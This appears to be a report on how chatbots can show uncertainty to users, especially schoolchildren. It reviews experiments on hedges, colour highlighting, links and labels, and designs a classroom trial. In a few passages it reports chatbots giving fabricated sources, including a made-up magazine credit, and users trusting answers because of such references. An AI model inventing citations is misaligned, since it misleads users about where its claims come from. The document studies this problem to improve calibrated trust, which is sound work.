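The chatbot's original answer about the footbridge gave 14 May 1887 with no sign of doubt. Suppose its confidence in the year is 60% and well calibrated, and the true year is still 1891.

"The bridge very likely opened on 14 May 1887" is the worst of the four sentences. Adults take "very likely" to mean about 85%, so the wording overstates the signal by 25 percentage points. The day and month add to the problem because they look copied from a record. A model left to choose its own hedge could easily produce this sentence.

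An impersonal hedge would be "It's unclear when the bridge opened, but it seems to have been in 1887." In the medical experiment, this type of hedge made the biggest difference to the answer it was attached to, and it didn't make people less willing to use the system. But here the hedge is false, because anyone who visits the town archive can find the date. Readers of impersonal hedges tended to blame the question or the sources, so the girl might write in her homework that nobody knows when the bridge opened, which would be a different mistake.

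Doubt can be expressed as a number, as in "The bridge opened in 1887 (60% confidence)." The number matches the signal, and an older student who understands percentages learns more from it than from any phrase. But the sentence states the claim outright, then adds the doubt in a bracket that is easy to skip or delete. A younger child may not know what the 60% refers to.

"I'm not sure when the bridge opened, but I think it was in 1887" is the best of the four versions for a general audience. It correctly presents the AI as the one lacking the information, its words are simple enough for most eight-year-olds, and it resembles the only hedge that significantly improved adults' accuracy. However, adults still accepted 48% of the wrong answers that came with a hedge of this kind.

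Two small changes might improve it. The hedge helped adults who then looked elsewhere, so the chatbot could say where to look: "I'm not sure when the bridge opened. I think it was in 1887, but the town archive will have the exact date." It could also put the details about the mill and the station in a separate sentence with no hedge, so that the girl doesn't reject two correct facts along with the wrong one.

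## Marking doubt with scores, highlights, sources and notices

When the girl reads "I'm not sure when the bridge opened, but I think it was in 1887", she sees the doubt before the date. A designer can instead leave the chatbot's wording unchanged and mark doubt with a bar beside the answer, colour behind uncertain words, links underneath or a notice at the bottom of the screen. Software can add these marks to any answer, but users can ignore them more easily than the opening words of a sentence. In experiments, some of these marks seem to have made adults trust wrong answers more.

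### A bar, a diagram and coloured words

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing a model's uncertainty. In their study, 192 American adults, nearly all with university degrees, answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which got four of them wrong. Everyone read the same AI answers and could open the links in them or search Google in a panel on the same page. One group of 48 saw no sign of uncertainty. The second saw a red bar that was longer when the model's uncertainty about its whole answer was higher. The third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for each. The fourth saw individual words coloured red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

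Coloured words made people agree with the AI more. People who saw them gave the AI's answer 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no sign of doubt. They accepted 58% of the wrong answers instead of 47%, and rejected 12% of the right ones instead of 18%. The effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so the colours seem to have raised trust in general. One possible reason is that most words in fluent text are easy to predict, so only a few are marked red, and the answer may look as if someone has checked it and found only small problems.

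The diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw no sign of doubt, but they made 28% fewer web searches and opened 43% fewer links. Twelve of them said they had not checked the answers, compared with five in the bar group and four in the word group. Reading the arguments for and against may have felt like checking, although every argument came from the model that had given the answer.

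People who saw the bar accepted more of the wrong answers (56%) and rejected more of the right ones (23%) than people who saw no sign of doubt, but chance could explain both differences. The bar and the diagram did make people less confident in their own answers, but none of the displays reliably improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

The questions were part of the problem. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. The uncertainty scores were also a weakness, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left them uncalibrated to match what current systems produce. They noted that such scores often indicate confidence even when the answer is wrong. Some participants noticed that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers.

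The method of estimating doubt also changed with the display. For the bar and the diagram, the researchers asked the model how uncertain it was, then adjusted the diagram's scores with a further calculation. For the coloured words, they used the probability the model had given each word, which reflects uncertainty about phrasing as well as facts. They argued that each level of detail needs its own method, and they checked that the three displays didn't obviously contradict one another. But the experiment still compares three combinations of signal and display, so it can't show whether colouring words would still raise agreement if the colours marked errors more accurately.

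### Where colour did help

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had much better results with colour in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. In their experiments, people chose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. The last question included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI often got this car's cargo space wrong because it gave the figure with the back seats up. On that question, 93% of the people using the search engine chose the right car, compared with 47% of those using the AI. Of the 30 who asked the AI only once, 23 got a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car.

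In the second experiment, 120 adults used the AI tool, and two-thirds of them saw colour-coded numbers. The software coloured only measurements, such as length or cargo volume. Both colour groups saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and one group also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the hard question, 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green and 53% of those who saw only red. Accuracy on the two easy questions was high in all three groups.

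The colours worked by making people ask follow-up questions. Among people in the coloured groups who began with a single question comparing both cars, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up when the AI's answers were right, and 15 of 31 did on the hard question. Without colours, only 2 of 19 did so on either occasion.

Several differences between the two studies could explain why colour helped with cars but not with medicine. The most important is probably how closely the colours matched the AI's accuracy. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the AI the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard question, so its right answers came with high confidence and its errors with low confidence. Few real chatbots have confidence scores that track accuracy so closely. The setup also meant that asking again produced the right number, whereas a pupil who asks a chatbot about the footbridge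 a second time may well get 1887 again.

The colours also marked less when they were used on cargo volumes than in the medical study. A cargo volume is either right or wrong, and everyone needed it to make the choice, so a red number showed exactly what to check. In the medical study, any word could be red, even one that didn't affect the answer. Some participants said the colours showed them where to look, but others called them "visual noise". Spatharioti and colleagues tried schemes with more than two colours in pilot tests and found them less effective, which counts against using shades of red.

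An earlier study of computer programmers supports the idea that it matters which parts are marked. Spatharioti and colleagues report that when Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted parts of AI-written code, highlighting what people were likely to edit was more effective than highlighting what the model had given a low probability. A history tutor could likewise mark only dates, names and quantities, and only when its signal gives good reason to doubt them.

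For the footbridge, that would mean marking only "1887". The designer could leave out the green, because red alone worked almost as well as both colours and green could make a wrong date more believable. Some pupils can't tell red from green, so the mark should also have an underline or a symbol, with a short instruction such as "Check this date". None of this has been tested with children. The evidence for colour comes mainly from one question about one car, answered by adults from a pool of unusually diligent online workers.

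### Why an unopened link can persuade

Links are the most common way to invite users to check an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of links and explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their study, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers took the facts from two children's books, but kept only questions that fewer than half of a separate group of adults had answered correctly. Theta gave some answers alone and others with an explanation, three links or both.

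Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When answers had no links, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 78%, and of wrong ones from 78% to 83%. Explanations also made people less curious. Among people shown a wrong answer, an explanation cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

Links were better at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, adding links raised the acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered that of wrong ones from 78% to 68%. With both links and an explanation, people accepted 80% of the right answers and 77% of the wrong ones, so they accepted wrong answers almost as often as they did with neither.

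The best choice depends on how often the chatbot is right. Theta's users did best with links alone, getting 53% of the questions right. If the same rates held for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, users would get about 71% right with links alone and 77% with links and an explanation, because the explanation would lead them to accept more of its right answers. A school may still prefer links alone for facts that pupils will copy into their work, but a maths tutor needs to give explanations.

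Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 did so every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that more careful people opened links.

But unopened links also had an effect. When Theta's answer was wrong, adding three links raised people's rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale and their confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4, although only 28% had opened a link. Some participants said that an answer was more credible simply because it had sources, and that a lack of sources was a red flag.

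Readers can learn to treat a reference as a sign of honesty without opening it, because people who make something up tend to avoid giving a source that would make the lie easy to catch. A chatbot can attach links to wrong answers as easily as to right ones, and when it does, the presence of a link no longer helps readers tell them apart. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which users tended to trust answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant, and trusted the answers less after checking the references.

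All the links in Theta's answers were real and relevant, and most seemed accurate. Bad links would offer pupils no protection and might still raise their trust, as Kim and colleagues warn. Chatbots do give false sources, such as the made-up magazine credit in Meta AI's story about Ukrainian soldiers. So before showing a link beside 1887, a developer should have software check that the page exists and gives that year. Quoting the sentence that contains the year would be better still, because the girl could compare it with the answer without leaving the page.

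### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions were accidental and occurred only in certain questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

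Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would suit maths better than isolated facts such as dates. The experiment didn't show how people would react to a highlighted contradiction in the explanation of a right answer, because no explanation of a right answer contained a contradiction.

### A search button on the same page

If few people open links, a designer might put a search engine beside the chatbot. *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot search study mentioned earlier, tested this with 199 adults, whose average age was 46. They answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which year a country first recognised internet access as a basic right. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. A button opened Google results for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

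People still relied too much on the chatbot. For each of the six questions, 82 people visited at least one page outside AI tools, while 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look, and the chatbot's correctness had no measurable effect on whether people looked. A search button therefore seems to help mainly those who would have checked anyway. Only about 1% of visits to pages outside AI tools came from the chatbot's own links.

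Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict better answers either. The researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search could easily lead to the same mistake. Everyone in the experiment had the button, so we can't tell how much worse people would have done without it. In the car experiment, an ordinary search engine was far better than the AI on the hard question.

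Half of the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". They agreed with wrong answers more often than participants who used the neutral version. This is another reason to leave warmth out of homework answers, although these participants were also adults.

### Several answers at once

If a chatbot answers the same question ten times and gives seven different years, it could show all seven. A pupil who doesn't understand percentages could still see that they can't all be right, although people don't always take disagreement as a warning.

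In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw the separate conclusions that an AI had drawn from different kinds of input, not just its combined advice. People followed the advice more often when the conclusions agreed. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions, even though the disagreement could have helped them find errors. One possible reason is that the screen didn't explain what the disagreement meant.

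*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested advice from several AIs at once. People often changed their answers to match a unanimous panel. When the AIs disagreed, people were less willing to follow the majority, but not necessarily more accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams answering questions with help from two AIs readily switched to an answer both AIs gave, and usually benefited. When the AIs disagreed, the teams more often failed to adopt correct answers.

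Showing several answers may not reduce people's trust in a chatbot, so it may do little to make them cautious. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) reports that it had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable people found the system. Some people checked the answers against one another. Others took the variety as a sign that the system knew a lot, which is reasonable for advice on what to cook but not for the year a bridge opened. In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee, Son and colleagues found more benefit, as inconsistent answers lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability and improved their understanding of the information.

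Agreement between attempts may be more dangerous than disagreement, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. A screen that reported "10 out of 10 attempts agree" would make such an error more convincing. A safer design would show nothing when the attempts agree and, when they don't, explain why that matters: "This chatbot gave seven different years when asked ten times. Look the date up before you use it." It is not known whether a nine-year-old would understand this notice.

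### Notices that appear on every answer

Most large chatbots display a notice saying the chatbot can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept wrong answers anyway. The notices may still help, because people might accept even more errors without them. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced overtrust.

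Such a notice can be expected, at most, to lower trust in all answers, because it appears under right and wrong ones alike. It might make pupils reject more right answers, as the text about ChatGPT's limits did with the Estonian students. Or it might have no effect, because pupils stop reading a line they see every day.

A notice could at least be more specific. "Can make mistakes" is true of a chatbot that gets one answer in three wrong and of one that gets one in a thousand wrong. "About 1 in 20 of this chatbot's answers to history questions is wrong" would give a class something to reason with, although it wouldn't show which answers were wrong. The developer would need to have measured that rate on pupils' questions.

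### Labels that something is AI-made

A label of origin, such as "AI-generated", identifies what produced a text or picture, not how likely it is to be right. People who distrust AI may read the label as a warning, but it applies equally to the correct details about the mill and the wrong date, because the chatbot produced both.

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, tested such labels on 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school in Henan, China, in one of the few display experiments with teenagers. A device tracked the students' eyes as they each looked at six replies written by AI accounts and six news posts with AI-generated pictures, all in a social media format. Half of the news posts were about false news. One group saw no labels, another saw simple ones such as "Image is AI-generated", and a third saw more detailed ones. Under a picture, for instance, the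 third group read that the AI had learned from a large number of images and that they should "carefully discern".

The simple label made students trust the AI accounts more and want to interact with them more, but trust the news posts less. The detailed label made students less willing to share the news posts, but had no clear effect on their trust in the AI accounts compared with no label. Students looked at the short picture label for longer than the detailed one, perhaps because the extra explanation put them off reading.

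Chen and colleagues suggest that students are relaxed about AI in conversation and more sceptical when credibility matters. A homework chatbot delivers facts in conversation, so it is hard to predict whether a label would raise or lower students' trust. The results are also fragile, because only 54 questionnaires were usable, fewer than 20 per group on average, and the researchers tested many outcomes, some of which could have been significant by chance. The labels affected trust and willingness to interact or share, but these measures don't show whether students became better at rejecting false information.

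Like the earlier results for labelled policy messages, this gives a designer no reason to expect an "AI-made" label to reduce overreliance. The label has other uses, such as stopping a child from thinking a person is replying.

### What companies and laws provide

The protections for teenagers that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in September 2025, including parental controls, mainly concerned sensitive content and signs of distress, not factual errors. Google came closer to displaying uncertainty when it opened its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) to teenagers in November 2023. It said a checking feature would run automatically the first time a teenager asked a factual question. The feature searched the web, then highlighted statements in green if it found similar content, and in orange if it found conflicting content or nothing relevant.

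Checking against the web has an advantage over asking the model how sure it is, because it can catch an error that the model makes every time. But finding similar content online doesn't prove that an answer is correct. If several websites had copied 1887 from one another, the wrong date could have turned green.

Laws have concentrated on telling people that something comes from an AI. Chen and colleagues note that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and adds requirements for minors. If an operator knows that a user is under 18, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. As passed in 2025, the law also requires measures against sexually explicit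 material for minors and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. None of these duties requires a chatbot to show how likely its answers are to be right, so a company could comply with the law and still present 1887 to a 13-year-old without any sign of doubt.

### The displays compared

Each pair of percentages in the table gives the rate without the display, then the rate with it. Rates from different experiments aren't directly comparable, because the questions differed in difficulty and people without a display accepted from 47% to 78% of wrong answers. The car experiment's figures are the share of people who chose the wrong car on the hard question. This is close to overreliance but not identical, since a few people may have got a right answer from the AI.

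| Display | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Who was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar for the whole answer | Accepted: 47% to 56% (could be chance) | Rejected: 18% to 23% (could be chance) | 192 adults across four groups (Villavicencio and colleagues) |
| Diagram with a score for each step | Accepted: 47% to 51% (could be chance), with less outside checking | Rejected: 18% to 18% | The same study |
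| Colour on any word | Accepted: 47% to 58% | Rejected: 18% to 12% | The same study |
| Colour on numbers only | Wrong choices: 74% to 42% with red and green, 47% with red alone | No clear change on easy questions | 120 adults (Spatharioti and colleagues) |
| Links without an explanation | Accepted: 78% to 68% | Rejected: 33% to 27% | 308 adults (Kim and colleagues, 2025) |
| Explanation without links | Accepted: 78% to 83% | Rejected: 33% to 22% | The same study |
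| Links and an explanation | Accepted: 78% to 77% | Rejected: 33% to 20% | The same study |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half the answers | Accepted: 67% to 52% | Rejected: 12% to 10% | 404 adults across four groups, in the medical study of hedges |
| Conflicting answers from two AIs | Not measured separately | Rejected more often than when the AIs agreed | Question-answering teams (*AI, Take the Wheel*) |
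| Standing "can make mistakes" notice | Not measured | Not measured | No direct test among these studies |
| "AI-made" label | Not measured; trust fell for news posts and rose for AI accounts | Not measured | 60 students aged 15 to 18 (Chen and colleagues) |

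## Testing whether a display works

Nearly all the figures for these displays come from adults, so anyone who wants to use them to convey uncertainty to 13-year-olds should test them with that age group. In the hypothetical trial below, three groups of pupils use the same homework chatbot. The first group sees plain answers. The second sees display A, a red warning on every answer. The third sees display B, which adds "I'm not sure" and a place to check, but only when the chatbot's confidence is low.

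### Setting up the trial

If pupils already know the answers, the trial will measure their knowledge instead of the display's effect. Kim and colleagues chose questions for their study of hedges that most people couldn't answer, that a search engine wouldn't answer immediately and that software could mark as right or wrong. A school could try 30 questions on another class of the same age and keep those that hardly anyone gets right. A patient pupil must still be able to find each answer, or a display that encourages checking can't help. The footbridge's opening date would qualify if the town archive has put its records online.

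Each question needs a right and a wrong answer, and software should choose at random which one each pupil sees. Half the pupils would then read that the bridge opened in 1887, and the other half that it opened in 1891. In Kim and colleagues' study, each question always came with the same answer, so the questions with wrong answers might have been harder. The wrong answers should be real chatbot errors where possible, because pupils may recognise invented ones by their style.

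Experimenters next have to decide which answers carry a warning. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, which is a good way to compare wordings. In a test of a finished product, the display has to follow the chatbot's real confidence signal and leave some wrong answers unmarked. Putting warnings only on wrong answers would test an error detector that doesn't exist.

Software should also randomly assign the displays to individual pupils within each class. If whole classes got different displays, a strong class could make a weak display look good. Pupils with different displays shouldn't be able to see each other's screens.

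The trial should follow whichever order pupils use in real homework, because asking for their own answer before showing them the chatbot's changes the situation. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to a correct AI answer only 34% of the time and to a wrong one 20% of the time. They were too reluctant to take advice, whereas a pupil who asks about an unfamiliar bridge has no first answer to defend.

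For each question, the software should record whether the pupil accepts the chatbot's answer, what she opens or searches for, how long she takes and what she finally writes. Her own account of her checking isn't enough. In Kim and colleagues' study, people with access to the AI said they had used its links for 64% to 72% of the answers, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read the link titles and counted that as reading the sources.

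Pupils also need an "I'm not sure" option. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people tried to tell AI teammates from human ones, left "not sure" answers out of its main accuracy score. Leaving them out would be a mistake here, because a display that moves a pupil from accepting 1887 to being unsure has worked. The experimenters should count "not sure" as not accepting, and also report it separately. They may see few such answers, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that AI advice made adults much less willing to say "I don't know", even with money at stake.

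AI systems playing pupils are a poor substitute for real pupils. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), from an institute developing a commercial test of AI skills, describes simulated candidates that were supposed to share too much information or check too much, but the AI playing them still mostly acted carefully. Simulated pupils might likewise notice every warning and open every link.

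### The same statements a week later

The effect of a warning can fade while the claim stays familiar, so the trial needs a second session. About a week later, pupils rate statements such as "The footbridge opened in 1887" from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), without the chatbot or the display. Each pupil should see only eight of the 12 questions in the first session, so that statements about the other four are new to her.

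Suppose pupils in the no-display group rate the errors they saw at 4.2 and new false statements at 3.6. If the display B group also rates the errors it saw at 3.6, the protection has lasted. If it rates them at 4.1, the display stopped some pupils copying the date into their homework but left nearly all of them with the same false impression. The list should also include true statements, because hedging a correct answer could leave pupils with lasting doubts about it.

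### A score for telling right from wrong

In the first session, pupils with no display accept 60% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. With either display, they accept only 40% of the wrong answers, but they accept 70% of the right ones with display A and 88% with display B. Reporting only the 20-percentage-point reduction in overreliance would make the two displays look equally good.

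Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one response. They measure the ability with a score called d-prime. Here it is:

d-prime = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 60% into 0.25 and 90% into 1.28. With no display, d-prime is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. A pupil who accepted right and wrong answers equally often would have a d-prime of 0, however trusting or suspicious she was.

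The general leaning is called response bias. It is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed, so a negative number means that pupils tend to accept.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d-prime | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 60% | 90% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Display A | 40% | 70% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Display B | 40% | 88% | 1.43 | −0.46 |

Display A makes pupils more suspicious of all answers and slightly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. If the red warning had only made them more cautious, with d-prime still at 1.03, they would have accepted 78% of the right answers instead of 70%. Display B also makes them more cautious, but it raises d-prime because it leads them to doubt mostly wrong answers.

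Real attempts to fight misinformation have had the same problem as display A. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that an online game meant to help people spot fake news improved their ability to tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

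Some extra suspicion may do less harm with chatbots than with news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis with 194,438 participants, found that people were already slightly better at doubting false news than at believing true news. The pupils in the example are instead better at believing correct answers than at doubting wrong ones.

Calculating d-prime for a single pupil needs a correction. If she accepts all four right answers, her rate is 100%, and z of 100% is infinite. The usual remedy, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* also used, is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number shown. Four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, and none out of four becomes 10%. With four answers of each kind, even a pupil who judges every answer correctly then scores only 2.56, and one different decision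 changes the score a lot, so the group figures are much more informative.

### When one answer in 20 is wrong

Half the answers in this trial are wrong, which makes it efficient for studying errors, but a good chatbot is wrong far less often. At the trial's error rate, pupils make good decisions 65% of the time with no display, 65% with display A and 74% with display B. The result changes if the chatbot is wrong only 5% of the time, or in 50 of 1,000 answers.

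| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 95 | 30 | 87.5% |
| Display A | 285 | 20 | 69.5% |
| Display B | 114 | 20 | 86.6% |

Display B now does slightly worse than no display, although pupils are just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as before. The display stops them accepting ten errors but makes them doubt 19 more right answers. By a simple count of good decisions, it helps only if the chatbot is wrong more than about 9% of the time. Berger and colleagues use their own model to reach a similar conclusion, that people do better by leaning towards an AI's advice when the AI is more accurate than they are.

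The calculation assumes that pupils would behave the same way with a more accurate chatbot. They probably wouldn't, because pupils who see many errors grow wary, while those who see few may accept more answers, both right and wrong. The experimenters can reduce this problem by waiting until the end to tell pupils which answers were wrong. They could also give another group a more realistic mixture, such as 19 right answers and one wrong, though they would need many more pupils to learn much about how pupils respond to wrong answers.

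### What a mistake costs

A count of good decisions treats accepting an error and doubting a right answer as equally bad. Display B is worthwhile at a 5% error rate if accepting an error is more than 1.9 times as costly, because it trades 19 doubts for ten errors. For any display that reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, the break-even ratio is:

(share of answers that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (rise in underreliance ÷ fall in overreliance)

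This ratio is (95 ÷ 5) × (2 ÷ 20) = 1.9 for display B and 19 for display A. If the chatbot were wrong only 1% of the time, display B's ratio would rise to 9.9.

For homework, a teacher can set the ratio by deciding how many right answers she would have pupils check needlessly to keep one wrong answer out of their work. If she chooses three, display B is worth using. Her choice should depend on what pupils do when they doubt an answer, which the trial's logs will record. Looking up a right date takes the girl only a few minutes, but if she deletes it and writes nothing, she loses a correct fact, which may be as bad as copying a wrong one. In that case the ratio is close to 1, and display B does more harm than good.

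Health questions need a separate figure. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 20% of young Italians in the EU Kids Online survey have asked AI for advice on physical health or fitness, compared with a European average of 15%. If a chatbot gives the wrong safe dose of a painkiller, a child who believes it could end up in hospital, while a child who doubts a right answer only has to ask a parent or pharmacist. The ratio might be in the hundreds. Even display A would be better than nothing at that ratio, but neither display would be good enough, because pupils still accept 40% of the wrong answers with either. If the ratio is above about 42, having an adult confirm every answer is better than relying on display B.

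Doubting a correct answer can also be more dangerous than trusting a wrong one, for example when a chatbot correctly tells a child with a swelling throat to get emergency help. The designers should therefore judge how harmful each mistake is separately for advice that reassures and advice to seek help, and shouldn't hedge the second kind.

### How many pupils to recruit

Suppose the experimenters want to be able to detect a fall in overreliance from 60% to 45%. That is smaller than the fall in the example, but it is as large as the one that first-person hedges produced in adults. They accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If each pupil judges one wrong answer, the number needed in each group is:

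(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

An experiment needs fewer pupils if each judges several wrong answers, but four judgments from one pupil contain less information than one from each of four pupils, because a trusting pupil tends to accept every answer. The intraclass correlation measures how similar a pupil's judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different pupils) to 1 (all the same). To adjust for this similarity, the experimenters take the number of judgments they would need if each came from a different pupil and multiply it by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of wrong answers each pupil judges and *r* is the correlation.

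Villavicencio and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.20 when they planned their study. With four wrong answers per pupil, the multiplier is 1.6, so each group needs 272 answers from 68 pupils. With eight, each group needs 51 pupils, so doubling the number of wrong answers per pupil saves only 17 pupils per group. The analysis must also allow for the similarity between answers from the same pupil, and for some errors being more believable than others. Kim and colleagues, like Villavicencio and colleagues, did this using statistical models with a separate starting level for each person and each question.

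The experimenters should recruit more pupils than the formula requires. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of 275 participants, and Kim and colleagues excluded a larger share. A school may have fewer careless participants than an online panel, but some pupils will be absent a week later.

A trial of this size can show that overreliance fell, but not that display B is worth having. If each of the 68 pupils also judges four right answers, the margin of error on the change in underreliance is about seven points either way. A measured rise of two points could therefore be anything from a fall of five to a rise of nine. A rise of nine would make the break-even ratio more than 8, rather than 1.9. Showing that d-prime rose from 1.03 to 1.43 would take roughly 170 pupils per group, even with four answers of each kind from every pupil. A school could combine its results with those of other schools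 that use the same questions.

### Asking children whether they trust the chatbot

Handing out a questionnaire is much easier than logging decisions, but most trust questionnaires are for adults. In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) adapted one for 289 pupils aged 9 to 11 at an Italian primary school. The pupils found items such as "My tendency to trust computers is high" hard to understand, and their answers to the six items were not very consistent with one another.

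The researchers then wrote a new scale, K-AI Trust, for children to complete after using an AI system, and tested the final version on 85 pupils. The published list has nine questions, but the analysis supports only seven. They include "Do you think that smart systems like ChatGPT are useful?" and "Would you rely on a computer to help you?" The seven items were reasonably consistent (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but a statistical model in which they all measured one kind of trust fitted the answers poorly.

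A bigger problem for testing a display is that none of the questions is about whether a particular answer is right. Several are about safety or the use of personal data. On the questions about safety and usefulness, "I don't know" is the middle option, so a child who doesn't know gets the same score as one with moderate trust. The researchers came closer to measuring overtrust in their background survey, where they asked whether what a voice assistant says is always true. Of the children, 50 said yes, 147 said sometimes, 52 said no, and the other 41 had never thought about it.

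Distrust may also need its own questions, because a pupil can find a chatbot useful and still doubt the dates it gives. In the adapted questionnaire, the item about distrusting computers was barely related to the others. The negative wording may have confused children, but adults show something similar. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most common adult questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that it measured trust and distrust as two separate things.

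Ragone and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires with observations of behaviour. In a display trial, K-AI Trust could help show whether a hedge puts nine-year-olds off the chatbot altogether. It can't show whether they accept fewer errors. A lower score isn't necessarily a success either, since display A would probably lower it too.

### Consent, and correcting the errors

The experimenters will deliberately show children false statements, so they need an ethics review, written consent from parents and agreement from the children. Ragone and colleagues and Ozturk and colleagues obtained all three. But in Ozturk and colleagues' workshops, all pupils did the same activities whether or not they had consent, and the planted errors stayed on for the whole course. A child whose parents had refused would apparently still have met the errors, even if the researchers didn't use her data. A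 school should give such pupils a version without planted errors.

The consent form can state that some of the chatbot's answers will be wrong and that the pupils will find out which ones at the end. This general warning may lower acceptance a little, but all three groups get it, so the comparison between displays is still fair.

If the experimenters correct the errors on the first day, they can't use the second session to measure what pupils would otherwise believe a week later. If they wait, some children will spend a week believing something false. Waiting is reasonable for the opening date of a footbridge, if the parents have agreed to it, but not for a painkiller dose or anything in next week's test. A trial about health could use harmless questions, such as how many bones a baby has, or skip the delayed ratings and correct every error immediately.

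Kim and colleagues ended their study by reminding participants that some of the medical information had been inaccurate. Children need more than a reminder, because they won't know which statements were wrong. After the final ratings, each pupil should get a list of the errors she saw, with the right answer and a source for each: "The chatbot said the bridge opened in 1887. It opened in 1891, according to the town archive." Pupils who miss the second session need the list too. A short quiz would show whether the corrections had worked, and the experimenters could go over any dates that pupils still got wrong.

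### Signs that a display is failing

| Sign | How it shows up | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| All acceptance falls | Pupils reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and d-prime stays the same or drops | The warning appears too often, or the confidence signal can't pick out errors |
| Checking falls | Pupils open fewer sources than the no-display group, especially for unmarked answers | Pupils treat the display, or its absence, as a check that someone else has done |
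| The effect fades with use | Acceptance of wrong answers climbs back towards the no-display level | Pupils have stopped noticing the display or have met too many false alarms |

The first two signs can appear in one session, but the third takes several weeks. A school could repeat the trial with new questions every week for a month. If pupils with display B accept 40% of the wrong answers in the first week and 55% in the fourth, while those with no display stay at 60%, the display has lost three-quarters of its benefit. The no-display group has to continue all month because its pupils may also become more careful or more careless as they get used to the chatbot.
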